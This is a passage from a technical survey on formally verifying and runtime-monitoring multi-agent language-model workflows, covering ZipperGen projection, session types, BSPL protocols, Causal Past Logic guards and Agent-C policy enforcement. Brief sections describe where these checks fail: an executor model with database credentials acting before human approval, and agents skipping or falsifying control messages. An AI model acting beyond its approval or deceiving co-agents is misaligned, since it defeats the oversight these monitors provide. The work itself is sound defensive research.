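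Grouping more sequences together does not always save time. Zhang, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Advantage of Coarser DPOR*, compared the classes obtained by swapping independent actions with the larger classes obtained by recording only where each read gets its value. If n threads write to a variable that no thread reads, the first method gives n! classes and the second gives one. But if the threads insert items into a list protected by a lock, both methods give n! classes. Larger classes also take more work to generate. In their tests, the checker with larger classes was 16.4 times as fast as the other on one program, but 7.8 times slower on another.

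Even counting the larger classes is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the ratio by sampling. With one minute of sampling, they chose the faster checker in 338 of 340 decisions. Their programs communicate through shared memory, so this success rate may not hold for agents that exchange messages.

### Compared with requirements on the causal order

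For some causal requirements, LTL with partial-order reduction works as well as a partial-order logic. For example, if the model generates all linearisations, the LTL formula "no change before the first approval" fails exactly when some change has no approval in its causal past. The reduction preserves the violation because approvals and changes are visible.

But LTL cannot require two events to be independent. Suppose two agents review a plan, and neither may see the other's review before writing its own. If their reviews a and b are independent, the system produces both ab and ba. Any LTL formula that holds on both sequences also holds on a system that produces only ab, in which the second reviewer may have read the first review. A partial-order logic can require that neither review be in the causal past of the other. With LTL, the modeller again has to add variables that track the causal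 past.

Partial-order reduction also removes only redundant orderings, so every distinct choice must still be explored. Must represents an unpredictable result as a choice from a finite set and explores every option. An agent that makes ten successive model calls, each with five possible outcomes, already has 9,765,625 executions, even though there is nothing to reorder.

A complete search also has to end. Neele and colleagues assume that the reduced state graph is finite, Laurent and colleagues exclude cycles, and Zhang and colleagues limit the length of executions. Even an agent that repeatedly checks for a reply is a problem for a stateless tool, because it adds an endless series of checks to the tree of runs. Must verifies only safety properties, which a finite execution can violate, so it cannot directly establish that every request eventually gets an answer.

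A reduced graph can be finite even when the full graph is infinite, as with the earlier example of a producer that sends items to a consumer without waiting for acknowledgements. If the formula refers only to sends, the search can always receive an item before sending the next, so the channel never holds more than one. If the formula also refers to receives, condition 3 forces the search to try another send whenever an item is waiting, so the channel can grow without limit. An existential channel bound guarantees a finite search for every formula on the causal order, but for sequence specifications, whether the search is finite depends on which events the formula mentions.

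## Agent workflows whose coordination is proved correct in advance

Instead of checking a finished system for deadlocks and messages read in the wrong order, developers can rule out these errors by first describing the whole interaction and then deriving each agent's program from that description. Bollig and colleagues use this approach in ZipperGen, their framework for language-model agents. They define the meaning of a workflow by message sequence charts (MSCs), so the specification does not order independent events.

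### Workflows with owned choices

A ZipperGen workflow describes the behaviour of all the agents in a single program. It has six constructs:

| Construct | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε | Nothing happens |
| msg A(x) → B(y) | A sends the value of x to B, which stores it in y |
| act A: y = f(x) | A performs action f on x and stores the result in y |
| P₁ ; P₂ | P₁ followed by P₂ |
| if c@B then P₁ else P₂ | B chooses between P₁ and P₂ |
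| while c@B do P₁ exit P₂ | Before each round, B decides whether to do P₁ again or leave through P₂ |

Actions are the opaque model calls, tool calls and human inputs described in the first section. Every choice and loop has one owner, here B, and the condition c may refer only to the owner's variables.

Each workflow stands for a set of MSCs. A message contributes a send and its matching receive, an action contributes one event, and a decision contributes an event that belongs to its owner and records the outcome. The semicolon joins MSCs agent by agent, so an agent that has finished its part of P₁ can begin P₂ while others are still executing P₁.

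All these small MSCs are complete, so a workflow is a structured way of writing an MSC graph with complete charts. The earlier results therefore apply to workflows, and a model checker can test a PDL or MSO requirement on one linearisation per execution. Because this check ignores the data and allows every decision to go either way, it may report a violation that could not occur in practice.

### Why an owner must announce its decisions

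Bollig and colleagues give an example in which agent A keeps tossing a coin and agent B performs one step in every round:

```
while heads@A do ( act A: heads = toss() ; act B: b = step() ) exit ε
```

A and B must complete the same number of rounds. After three steps, B must perform a fourth if A's third toss was heads, and stop otherwise. B has received no messages, so its local history is the same in both cases, and no program for B can be right in both. The earlier loop over two independent messages was impossible to implement for the same reason.

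Projection solves the problem by adding messages that are not in the workflow:

```
program for A                   program for B

while heads:                    while A's next message is "continue":
    send "continue" to B            b = step()
    heads = toss()
send "stop" to B
```

In general, the owner of a choice or loop sends each decision to every other agent that appears anywhere inside the construct. These control messages carry a reserved tag, so no agent can mistake them for ordinary ones. For n agents and a workflow of size |P|, the projected programs have total size at most n|P| + 2(n − 1)|P|.

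The added messages also change the causal order. In the workflow's MSCs, all of A's events are independent of all of B's, but in the implementation A's first toss precedes B's second step, and B can infer that this toss was heads. Projection therefore preserves any required order between events but can break a requirement that two events be independent. If two agents must not learn anything about each other's decisions, a team has to check the projected programs with their control messages included.

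### A result that arrives before the critique

The review workflow from the first section shows why agents must do more than read messages as they arrive. The planner sends its plan to the executor whether or not it also asks for a review, and the orchestrator collects the result and any critique.

Suppose that, without control messages, each agent repeatedly checks its channels and takes the first message it finds. The executor may finish before the reviewer has even opened the plan, so the orchestrator finds only a result. It should finalise immediately if there is no review, but if there is one, the workflow requires it to receive the critique first. Once it has taken the result, no continuation can make the execution conform to the workflow. Bollig and colleagues point out that polling can fail in this way even for programs that satisfy the "local choice" conditions of earlier research.

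Projection produces the following programs:

| Agent | Local program |
|---|---|
| Planner | Make the plan and decide about review. Send the decision to the reviewer and the orchestrator. If "yes", send the plan to the reviewer; if "no", record that there was no review. Then send the plan to the executor. |
| Reviewer | Receive the decision. If "yes", receive the plan, review it and send the critique to the orchestrator. |
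| Executor | Receive the plan, execute it and send the result to the orchestrator. |
| Orchestrator | Receive the decision. If "yes", receive the critique. Then receive the result and finalise. |

The executor appears in neither branch, so it does not need to receive the decision. An early result from the executor waits in its channel while the orchestrator reads from the reviewer's channel. This requires a separate channel for each pair of agents. If the orchestrator had a single first-in-first-out mailbox, an early result could block the critique behind it and leave the orchestrator stuck.

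### The theorems and what Lean has checked

The theorems compare a workflow P with its projected programs after erasing the control messages. They apply if P is well typed, which mainly means each recipient expects the kind of data the sender sends.

1. For every MSC of P, the projected programs have a complete execution that becomes this MSC after erasure.
2. Every complete execution of the projected programs becomes an MSC of P after erasure.
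3. The projected programs are deadlock-free: every partial execution can continue to a complete one.

The proofs proceed by induction on the structure of the workflow. The difficult case is P₁ ; P₂, because some agents may already be working on P₂ while others are still in P₁. The "Zipper lemma", which gives the framework its name, states that the slower agents can always finish P₁ in a way that fits the work already done on P₂. The third theorem follows by applying the lemma to a workflow with nothing after it.

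Bollig and colleagues formalised all their definitions and checked all their results in Lean 4, a proof assistant that verifies every step of a proof. The Lean versions of the first two theorems add the hypothesis that ordinary messages and actions never use the data type reserved for control tags. The deadlock-freedom result does not need this hypothesis. The proofs do not rule out programming errors in ZipperGen itself, which is a Python program whose structure follows the definitions.

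The theorems cover only finite executions and assume that every loop eventually ends, so they do not apply to an agent that answers requests indefinitely. Deadlock-freedom means only that a way to finish exists. If a model call never returns, the agents that depend on it wait forever. Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work.

### Two models agree on a diagnosis

Their longest example is a workflow in which two language models judge whether a diagnosis, such as sepsis, fits a patient's notes.

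1. The user sends the notes and the proposed diagnosis to both models, and each makes its own assessment.
2. The second model sends its verdict to the first, which checks whether they agree.
3. While they disagree and the round limit allows it, they exchange verdicts and reasons and reconsider. The second model then sends its new verdict to the first, which checks again.
4. The first model sends the user the agreed verdict, or "unknown" if they never agreed.

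The first model controls the loop. In a run of three rounds, the agents send 13 ordinary messages and 4 control messages. Some of the control messages are redundant. For example, each "continue" comes just before a message with the first model's verdict and reasons, from which the second model could have learned the same thing. But the redundant messages add very little overhead compared with a model call.

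The workflow is deadlock-free by construction, and its MSCs show that the two initial assessments are independent. The control messages don't affect that independence, because the first one comes after both assessments. The limit on the number of rounds holds only if the function that counts rounds adds one each time, and projection treats that function as opaque. None of these properties makes the diagnosis more likely to be right. Two models trained on similar data may well make the same mistake, even though neither receives the other's answer.

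### Workflows that a model writes at run time

ZipperGen lets a language model write a workflow during execution, for tasks that nobody knows how to divide in advance. The framework validates the workflow, projects it and runs it, and guarantees that it is free of deadlocks, just as it does for a workflow written by hand. Writing one workflow is easier for the model than writing a separate program for each agent, because the model doesn't have to make every send match a receive in every branch.

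By default, the model may only arrange supplied actions in a sequence. The developer can also allow choices, loops and new actions. The generated workflow cannot read the variables of the workflow that called it, but its actions can still affect the outside world, for instance by changing a file.

Bollig and colleagues tested this by asking models to distribute the expression (2 − 4)·(2 + 3) + 3/(3 − x) over three calculator agents. If x = 3, the division is impossible and the whole result should be 0. Each model had ten runs, five with x = 2 and five with x = 3, and up to eight attempts per run to produce a valid workflow.

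| Model | Valid at first attempt | Valid within eight attempts | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 produced a valid workflow every time but had the most wrong answers. In the incorrect workflows, the model had replaced only the division with 0, which gives −10 instead of 0. Validation cannot detect this kind of error, because the messages match and the types are right. All six models are old, so their success rates are weak evidence about current models, but a valid workflow can be incorrect whichever model writes it.

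### Session types and the test of implementability

Multiparty session types are an older and more widely used form of projection. *What Is a Good Projection?* (Masters and Yoshida, 2026) reports that these types are available in more than 25 programming languages. A programmer writes a "global type" that describes the messages, and projection turns it into a local type for each participant. A type checker then compares each participant's program with its local type. Programs that pass should never receive an unexpected message or deadlock.

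*Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types* (2026) defines projection as a partial function, so unlike ZipperGen's projection, it can fail. If an agent isn't told which branch was chosen, projection tries to merge the agent's behaviour in the different branches, which is possible only if those behaviours are compatible. In the coin-toss loop, B would have to continue in one branch and stop in the other, so the designer would have to add the missing message to the global type by hand.

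Researchers have made mistakes about which projection methods are correct. Masters and Yoshida proved eight published methods sound for both handshakes and first-in-first-out queues, and four others unsound. With those four, programs can pass the type check but stop conforming to any global type after some communication.

Li, Stutz and colleagues (2024) note in *Characterizing Implementability of Global Protocols with Infinite States and Data* that many sound methods often reject protocols that do have an implementation. A protocol is implementable if there are local programs, one per participant, that never deadlock and together produce exactly the protocol's behaviour, so they cannot add control messages. Li and colleagues found an exact test for implementability. Li and Wies (2025) then verified it in *Certified Implementability of Global Multiparty Protocols*, using about 15,000 lines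 of code for the proof assistant Rocq.

The test considers pairs of global states that some agent cannot distinguish, because its own sends and receives have been the same in both. It has three conditions:

- If the agent can send a message in one of the states, the same message must be a possible next step for it from the other.
- If the agent should next receive from p in one state and from a different agent in the other, the expected message from p must not be able to arrive early in the second state.
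- The agent must not have to send in one state and receive in the other.

Li and Wies illustrate the test with two bidders who want to share the cost of a book. The seller tells only the first bidder the price, but the protocol requires the second bidder to bid less than it. The second bidder's history is the same whether the book costs 10 or 100, yet a bid of 50 is allowed only if the book costs 100. This violates the first condition. Without the limit on the bid, the protocol is implementable.

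The test applies to protocols in which a single sender decides at every branching point. Without this restriction, implementability is undecidable. Li and colleagues proved that deciding implementability is co-NP-complete for finite protocols with an explicit list of states, so short evidence can show that a protocol is not implementable, but finding that evidence may take exponential time. With unlimited data, the problem is undecidable in general.

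The work in Rocq also uncovered an error that bears on the choice between sequences and partial orders. Li and colleagues had defined a protocol's behaviour as a set of sequences. Such a set must be closed under reordering, but their definition ensured this only for finite sequences. In the counterexample, p sends messages to q, either forever or until it decides to stop, and r sends one message to s after p has stopped. The events of p and r are independent, so r may send first. An implementation must allow this whenever p eventually stops, and r receives no information about whether p will stop. The implementation must therefore also allow the infinite sequence in which r sends first and p never stops. The original definition excluded that sequence, so the protocol passed the test although it was not implementable. Li and Wies corrected the definition without having to change the test.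 ZipperGen avoids this difficulty both by using MSCs and by leaving out infinite executions.

Implementability also depends on the network. Li and Wies (2026), in *Implementability of Global Distributed Protocols modulo Network Architectures*, consider a scheduler that gives a whole task to one worker or half to each of two. Worker 1 may pass work on to worker 2. If worker 2 finds only a message from worker 1 that reads "half", it cannot tell whether the scheduler has also sent it a half, which is the same kind of ambiguity the orchestrator faced in the review workflow. If worker 1 uses a distinct label when it passes on part of a whole task, the protocol becomes implementable with a separate first-in-first-out channel from each sender. The label is not enough if worker 2 has a single first-in-first-out mailbox, because worker 1's message may arrive before the scheduler's and block it. With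 the label and an unordered mailbox, the protocol is implementable.

ZipperGen does not need this test because it supplies the missing information itself. The test is more useful when the messages are already fixed, for example because several companies have agreed on a protocol, or when a control message would reveal a decision that its recipient should not know.

### Protocols without a fixed order

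The Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL) uses labels on a message's parameters, rather than a specified order of messages, to determine when an agent may send the message. The agent must already know every "in" parameter and must not yet know any "out" or "nil" parameter. By sending the message, it creates values for the "out" parameters, while the "nil" parameters remain unknown. Under the semantics given in *Langshaw* (2026), an agent knows the values in the messages it has sent or received, and these values never change.

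Joshi, Singh and Chopra, in *Ahoy*, use a purchase as their example:

| Message | From → to | "In" parameters | "Out" parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Buyer → seller | None | ID, item |
| Quote | Seller → buyer | ID, item | Price |
| Accept | Buyer → seller | ID, item, price | Address, response |
| Reject | Buyer → seller | ID, item, price | Outcome, response |
| Ship | Seller → shipper | ID, item, address | Shipped |
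| Deliver | Shipper → buyer | ID, item, address | Outcome |
| Completed | Buyer → seller | ID, item, price | Satisfaction |

The seller cannot ship before the buyer accepts, because only an acceptance contains the address. The buyer cannot both accept and reject, because each message creates the response, which can be created only once. Both conditions concern the causal past of the message being sent, so each agent can check them on its own, and messages may arrive in any order.

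The order of the rows has no effect, which can surprise a designer. Under these rules, the buyer may send "completed" as soon as it has a quote, before it has accepted anything. If "outcome" were an "in" parameter of that message, the buyer would have to wait for a delivery or a rejection before sending it.

The local rule is also insufficient if two agents can create the same parameter. For example, if the seller could cancel a purchase by creating the response itself, it might do so just as the buyer accepts, because neither would know about the other's message. Designers therefore still need to verify a protocol before using it. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) compares BSPL to an assembly language because BSPL doesn't separate information that matters to the business from information that only coordinates the agents.

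In BSPL, the orchestrator of the review workflow could receive the critique and the result in either order, and its final message would have both as "in" parameters. But a choice that affects another agent still requires a message. If there is no review, some agent must tell the orchestrator, for example by sending "no review" as the value of the critique.

Ahoy lets language models take part in BSPL protocols without special programming. A software adapter tracks the information the agent has and gives the model a list of the messages it may send. The model picks one and fills in the new values, and the adapter checks the message before sending it. Joshi and colleagues tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5. As a buyer, the agent received quotes of $5 and $4 for a pen and accepted the cheaper one. In another test, it played roles in two protocols at once and handled 20 messages without mixing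 up their data.

The adapter never had to reject a message in the tests. This is encouraging, but the tests were few and used one small model. Joshi and colleagues list comparisons with baselines and other models as future work. The tests also show little about how the adapter handles a model that tries to break the rules.

### Behaviour outside the projected programs

In ZipperGen, a model runs only inside an action, and the projected program sends and receives the messages. The theorems therefore don't rule out false or harmful answers from a model. If a workflow places a database change after a request for human approval, projection preserves that order. But the workflow must also branch on the human's answer, or the change will go ahead even if the human refuses.

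The guarantee fails if an agent can act in other ways. For example, if the executor's model has the database password while it drafts the change, it could alter the database before anyone has approved. Two agents that write to a shared file can also influence each other without any message in the MSC, so events that look independent may not be. To rule this out, the developer has to restrict the tools and credentials available in each action.

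An agent under someone else's control may not run its projected program. It could skip a control message or send one that contradicts its actual decision, and the other agents might then wait forever. Ahoy's adapter checks what its own agent sends, but it cannot force another company's agent to use one.

An agent that can follow a protocol may still have no reason to follow it. In *Pact*, Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026) address this with a language that adds the agents' choices, preferences and prior beliefs to a global program, so that each protocol corresponds to a game in the sense of game theory. They have built a preliminary tool that computes how agents should act in such a game, but have not yet proved that the projection from protocols to game models is correct.

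## Monitors that use only what an agent could know

Projection fixes which messages the agents exchange, but many decisions depend on what the agents discover while they work. A runtime monitor can check such a decision when an agent makes it. Bollig extends ZipperGen with such monitors. A branch or loop condition may refer to other agents' past states, but only to those in the deciding agent's causal past.

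### A merge while a failure report is in transit

Bollig's main example is a team of coding agents. An orchestrator gives a patch to a tester and a security reviewer, and later proposes it to a committer for merging. The committer may merge only if the required tests have passed with no later failure, the security scan has cleared the patch with no later critical issue, and both results are for the version now proposed. The tester and security reviewer may keep checking after their first reports, so they can find a regression in a patch that has already passed.

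The following table shows one such execution for version 7 of a patch. It leaves out the security reviewer, which has cleared this version.

| Event | Process | Step |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | orchestrator | sends version 7 to the tester |
| t1 | tester | receives it and sets its status to "pending" |
| t2 | tester | completes the required tests and sets its status to "passed" |
| t3 | tester | sends the result to the committer |
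| c1 | committer | receives the result |
| o2 | orchestrator | sends the committer a proposal to merge version 7 |
| t4 | tester | finds a regression and sets its status to "failed" |
| t5 | tester | sends the new status to the committer |
| c2 | committer | receives the proposal |
| c3 | committer | decides whether to merge |

The message from t5 is still in transit when the committer decides. A monitor that reads a log ordered by send time finds the failure before the decision and blocks the merge. A monitor that uses the causal past of c3 finds the pass but not the failure, so it permits the merge.

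This execution has 60 linearisations. The failure t4 comes before the decision c3 in 55 of them and after it in the other 5, so the requirement "no failure before the merge" is not closed under reordering. The committer's own history is the same in all 60, so no program for the committer could merge in exactly the 5 where the failure comes after the decision.

A log ordered by send time also depends on clocks on different machines. *Efficient Detection of Global Properties in Distributed Systems* (2000) points out that without synchronised clocks, no process can in general determine the order of events on different processors. Protocols such as NTP keep the difference between clocks within a bound (*Approximate Distributed Monitoring Under Partial Synchrony*, 2025), so two timestamps that differ by more than that bound are in the right order. Agents whose steps take seconds will often leave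 gaps that large. The log's order may therefore well be correct, but the committer could not have known at c3 that the failure came first.

### Causal Past Logic

Bollig writes the conditions in Causal Past Logic (CPL), which has terms t, basic conditions α and formulas φ:

```
t ::= x | @A.x
α ::= p(t1, ..., tn)
φ ::= α | @A(φ) | Y φ | φ S φ | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | ¬φ
```

A formula is evaluated at an event e of some agent. The central notion is the latest visible event of an agent A, the last event of A in the causal past of e. It is unique because A performs its events one after another. If e belongs to A, it is e itself.

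- x is the value of a variable in the current agent's memory, and @A.x is its value at the latest visible event of A.
- @A(φ) holds if φ holds at the latest visible event of A.
- Y φ ("yesterday") holds if φ held at the same agent's previous event.
- φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") holds if ψ held at the current event or an earlier event of the same agent, and φ has held at every event of that agent after it.

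If no event of A is visible, @A(φ) is false, and so is any basic condition that contains @A.x. The operator @A resembles Latest_p in the earlier formula for the remote switch.

The committer's guard, the condition it checks before merging, is

```
  @Tester.candidate = candidate  ∧  @Security.candidate = candidate
∧ @Tester((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)
∧ @Security((status ≠ critical ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = cleared)
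```

where "candidate" is the version an agent is working on. The formula with S in the second line follows the tester's own sequence of events. It is false at t1, true at t2 and t3, and false again from t4. If the tester had merely begun further checks and set its status to "checking", the formula would have stayed true.

The condition "status ≠ pending" prevents a test result for one version from counting for the next. When the tester starts on version 8, a single event sets its candidate to 8 and its status to "pending". Without the condition, the pass for version 7 would still satisfy the formula while the candidate was already 8, and the committer could merge version 8 untested. The method also requires each reviewer to handle one version at a time. A team that wants to test two versions at the same time has to model two testers or store a separate status for each version.

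Simpler guards can be subtly wrong. CPL defines P_A(φ) as @A(true S φ), meaning that some visible event of A satisfied φ, so the guard P_Tester(status = passed) stays true even after a visible failure. The guard ¬P_Tester(status = failed) is true for a committer that has heard nothing from the tester. Bollig's guard avoids both mistakes by requiring evidence of a pass that no visible event has cancelled.

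### One receive, step by step

To evaluate such guards, each agent's monitor stores three things besides the agent's own variables:

- a vector clock, which counts how many events of each agent are in the causal past;
- the truth value of every subformula at the latest visible event of each agent;
- the values of the variables that guards read from other agents, which in this example means only "candidate".

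Every message carries a copy of all three, including the control messages that projection adds. When a message arrives, the monitor does the following:

1. For each agent with a higher count in the message than in the receiver's own clock, copy that agent's truth values and variables from the message.
2. Set each count to the larger of the two.
3. Save the receiver's truth values from its previous event, which Y and S need.
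4. Add one to the receiver's own count and update its variables.
5. Evaluate every subformula, starting with the smallest, and store the results.

For events other than receives, the monitor starts at step 3. If the event is a send, the monitor finishes by attaching the new clock and values to the message.

The table follows the committer, with clocks in the order orchestrator, tester, committer.

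| Event | Clock in the message | Committer's clock afterwards | Stored value of the tester's S formula | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 3, 1) | true | false, because there is no proposal yet |
| c2 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 3, 2) | true | true |
| c3 | none | (2, 3, 3) | true | true |

At c2, only the orchestrator's count is higher in the message than in the committer's record (2 against 1), so the monitor replaces the orchestrator's values and keeps the tester's, which came with the earlier message. It then adds one to the committer's count and stores 7 as the committer's candidate. The tester's candidate is also 7 and the stored truth value is "true", so the guard holds. The guard still holds at c3, and the committer merges.

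The failure report has the clock (1, 5, 0). When it arrives, the tester's count rises from 3 to 5, the monitor copies the value "false", and the guard no longer holds. If the failure report had arrived before the report of the pass, the committer would already have had the count 5 and would have ignored the older values. A committer that only remembered the last report it received would, in that case, have kept "passed".

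Information can also arrive indirectly. If the tester had told the orchestrator about the failure before o2, the proposal would have carried a tester count above 3 together with the value "false". The committer would then have refused to merge, even if the orchestrator's language model had overlooked the failure and the direct report was still in transit.

Bollig notes that a committer could instead reconstruct the tester's history from the reports it receives, for instance with sequence numbers. This takes little work when two reviewers report directly. CPL is more useful when reports pass through other agents, since each of those agents would otherwise have to forward the right numbers.

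### The correctness theorem

Bollig's theorem is that, immediately after an agent's monitor processes an event e, the value it has computed for each formula is "true" exactly if the formula holds at e in the MSC.

The proof is by induction, and the interesting case is a receive. After the receive, the visible events of a third agent C are those that the receiver could already see and those that the sender could see when it sent the message. Both sets consist of the first few events in C's sequence, so one contains the other. The larger count and the values that belong to it are therefore correct. This argument requires each receive to obtain exactly the data that the monitor attached to the matching send, but it does not require first-in-first-out channels.

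Bollig used Lean 4 to formalise the definitions of MSCs and CPL, the evaluation of formulas, the update at each event and the theorem. The Lean proof represents the tables as mathematical functions and truth values as propositions. It does not cover the finite representation of the tables, the bounds on their size or the executable evaluation, so the Python implementation could still contain errors.

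The monitor's correctness theorem, like the theorems about projection, does not cover a model's mistakes or information passed outside the messages, such as a failure that the tester records only in a shared file.

The counts in the clock grow as long as the run continues. Bollig relates this growth to a result that deterministic finite-state processes cannot always track the latest information about each other when channels are unbounded. In practice, the length of the run limits the counts.

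### Time and message size

In Bollig's measurements, the complete merge guard, with four agents and 16 subformulas, took 0.047 milliseconds for a local action, 0.069 for a send and 0.072 for a receive, and added 1.2 KB of monitor data to each message. The other measurements use an artificial guard that joins conditions with "and".

| Agents | Conditions | Variables read from other agents | Time per receive (ms) | Data per message (KB) |
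|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 0.154 | 1.1 |
| 32 | 16 | 4 | 0.557 | 17.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.102 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | 0.764 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 128 | 1 | 1.448 | 27.3 |
| 8 | 128 | 128 | 2.903 | 58.0 |

The times exclude encoding and sending the data, but they are tiny compared with the seconds an agent waits for a language model. The size of the data grows with the number of agents multiplied by the number of subformulas and variables. If each of 32 agents sends one message to every other, the 992 messages carry about 17 MB of monitor data in total, which most networks can easily handle. A guard that reads a long text from another agent would add more data, because every message would include a copy of that text.

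### Guards written by a coding agent

Bollig also tested whether a coding agent, Codex with the model gpt-6-astra at low reasoning effort, could write the guards. It received a short prose description and ZipperGen's standard guide, which has an example of reading another agent's variable but no example of a temporal operator. Both tasks involved a chain of four agents, L0 to L3, and each was run three times.

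In one task, L3 had to report the result of a coin toss stored at L0, although the messages along the chain contained only a meaningless token. All three runs produced the correct condition, @L0.outcome = heads.

In the other task, L0 recorded three status updates before the chain began. A pass remained valid during further checking, a failure cancelled it, and a later pass restored it. The correct guard is

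@L0(status ≠ failed S status = passed)

Two runs found the operator by looking through the names and documentation in the ZipperGen package. The third run initially used a name that did not exist, which validation rejected. It then placed S outside @L0, which made the guard follow the history of L3 instead of L0. L3 learns about L0 only once, at the end of the chain, so after the updates "passed, checking, checking" it would never have seen an event at which the status was "passed". The agent found the mistake through its own tests and corrected the guard. All three final versions gave the right answer for all 27 possible histories.

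Six runs on two small tasks are not much evidence. They did not test whether the agent would remember to compare versions, which the merge guard has to do. The misplaced S is also a reason for caution, because the faulty guard used only valid names and would have failed silently for some histories.

### The origin of the idea

CPL adapts PT-DTL, a logic that Sen, Vardhan and colleagues designed for distributed programs in general (*Efficient decentralized monitoring of safety in distributed systems*, 2004). A PT-DTL formula belongs to one process and describes the information that process has. It can contain "remote" formulas and expressions, which refer to another process's state, using the latest information the first process has about it. A data structure called a knowledge vector travels with the program's messages and keeps this information up to date.

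Francalanza, Pérez and Sánchez emphasise in their survey, *Runtime Verification for Decentralized and Distributed Systems*, that these monitors communicate only by adding data to messages the program already sends. The monitors therefore don't change the pattern of communication, and they don't need a global clock.

PT-DTL assumes that every process knows the initial values of all the others, whereas CPL makes a condition about another agent false if no event of that agent is visible. The CPL rule is safer for a merge guard, because silence from the tester cannot count as a pass. Sen and colleagues use PT-DTL to check a program for violations, while Bollig uses the value of a CPL formula to decide which branch the program takes.

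### Monitors that read a single action history

Most runtime checks for language-model agents read one sequence of actions. *AgentSpec* (2025) describes a language for rules with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, conditions to check, and a response. For example, when an agent is about to make a payment above a certain amount, a rule can require the user to confirm it.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, look at requirements on the order of an agent's actions. Their system, Agent-C, keeps a list of the agent's tool calls with their inputs, outputs and relevant data from the tools. Developers write rules such as "before the agent reads an order, it must have looked up the user, the lookup must have succeeded, and the order must belong to that user". Agent-C works as follows:

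1. The model proposes a tool call.
2. Agent-C queries the tools for any data that the rules mention.
3. A solver for logical formulas checks whether the list would still satisfy the rules if the call were added.
4. If not, the model generates a different call, until one complies or the model runs out of attempts.

On customer service tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policies in 77.4% of cases without Agent-C and GPT-5 in 83.7%. With Agent-C both reached 100%, as expected of a system that blocks every call that breaks a rule. The share of tasks completed within the policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, so blocking these calls did not make the agents less useful. Open-weight models averaged 37.79% compliance without protection, 82.27% with AgentSpec's rules and 100% with Agent-C.

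A list is the right structure for a single agent that makes one call at a time. The agent's events are already in sequence, so the log matches the causal order and CPL would add nothing. When several independent agents contribute to the same list, whoever builds it has to choose an order for their events. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a framework that splits each policy clause into conditions on place, time and text, and checks them all on "one canonical event stream". If independent agents produce that stream, whether the conditions on time hold can depend on the order chosen.

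### Testing a property on the linearisations of a run

A central monitor can avoid choosing one order by considering all linearisations of a recorded run. Cooper and Marzullo (1991), in *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates*, introduced two ways of doing so for a condition on the global state:

- The condition *possibly* held if at least one linearisation passes through a state that satisfies it.
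- The condition *definitely* held if every linearisation passes through such a state.

The processes send the monitor their local states with vector clocks, which the monitor uses to determine which local states could have occurred together. It then constructs the possible global states level by level, where a state's level is the number of events so far. To check "possibly", it searches for a global state that satisfies the condition. To check "definitely", it keeps only the global states that the system can reach without the condition ever holding. If none are left at some level, the condition definitely held.

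The 60 linearisations of the merge example pass through 25 global states, and the method gives these answers:

| Condition on the global state | Possibly | Definitely |
|---|---|---|
| The tester's status is "failed" and the committer has not decided | Yes | No |
| The committer has merged and the tester's status is "passed" | Yes | No |
| The committer has merged and the tester's status is "failed" | Yes | Yes |

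The first two answers follow from the independence of t4 and c3. The third is the incident the team wanted to avoid, and it is present at the end of every linearisation. The guard on the causal past was true when the committer evaluated it, so it did not detect the incident. The central monitor did, but only after the merge.

The drawback is the number of global states, which can be on the order of kⁿ for n processes with up to k events each, or about 100 million for four agents with 100 events each. Cooper and Marzullo reduce this number by having processes report only events that could affect the condition. Francalanza and colleagues describe a proof that detection is NP-hard even for quite simple conditions, but they also list types of condition that have efficient algorithms, including those that join statements about individual processes with "and", as all three rows of the table do.

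Requirements on the order of events lead to a similar problem. Massart and Meuter, in *Efficient online monitoring of Ltl properties for asynchronous distributed systems*, check whether every linearisation of a run satisfies an LTL formula. In their example, one controller must close valve A before another opens valve B. If these events are independent, the check reports a violation even if A happened to close first, because nothing in the system ensured this order. It would also report that the merge example violates "no failure before the merge", since 55 linearisations do. Sen, Roşu and Agha, in *Online Efficient Predictive Safety Analysis of Multithreaded Programs*, use this idea to predict faults from successful runs of multithreaded programs.

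Finding a linearisation that violates an LTL formula is NP-complete, and Massart and Meuter report that standard partial-order reduction does not help. Their monitor groups many global states together by marking an event as optional for as long as it cannot affect the verdict, instead of considering separately the cases where it has and has not happened. This works well in their experiments, but the worst case remains exponential.

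Genon, Massart and Meuter, in *Monitoring Distributed Controllers*, argue that distributed control systems need formulas on sequences. The valves support their case, because water flows according to the real order of events, whatever the controllers know. Massart and Meuter also point out that PT-DTL cannot express some useful global requirements, such as "every a is eventually followed by a state in which b and c are both true". CPL has the same limitation if b and c concern different agents, because its formulas refer only to the past of one agent's event. CPL can therefore be used to check whether an agent had the evidence required for a decision, while a check of all linearisations determines whether the system enforced an order.

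### Is it safe to merge without knowing about the failure?

An obvious objection is that the guard permits a bad merge. The tester had already found the regression, and a monitor with the full log would have prevented the damage.

With the messages in the example, however, the committer cannot do better, because its history would have been the same if the tester had never found a regression. Any rule that makes the committer refuse to merge in this execution would also make it refuse when the patch is fine, so it could never merge based on this report. A monitor with a central log can block the merge only if the committer waits for its permission. That permission is another message, and the monitor may send it while a failure report is still on its way to the log.

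The objection does show that a pass received earlier may be too old to act on. This is a particular problem for language-model agents, according to *CoAgent* (2026), because whatever an agent has read stays in its context as a fixed premise. The agent keeps relying on it until the system makes it reread the value or notifies it of the change.

The committer can therefore ask for confirmation. It records the version it is asking about in a variable "asked", sends the tester a question and waits for the reply. In CPL, one can add the condition

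@Tester(@Committer.asked = candidate)

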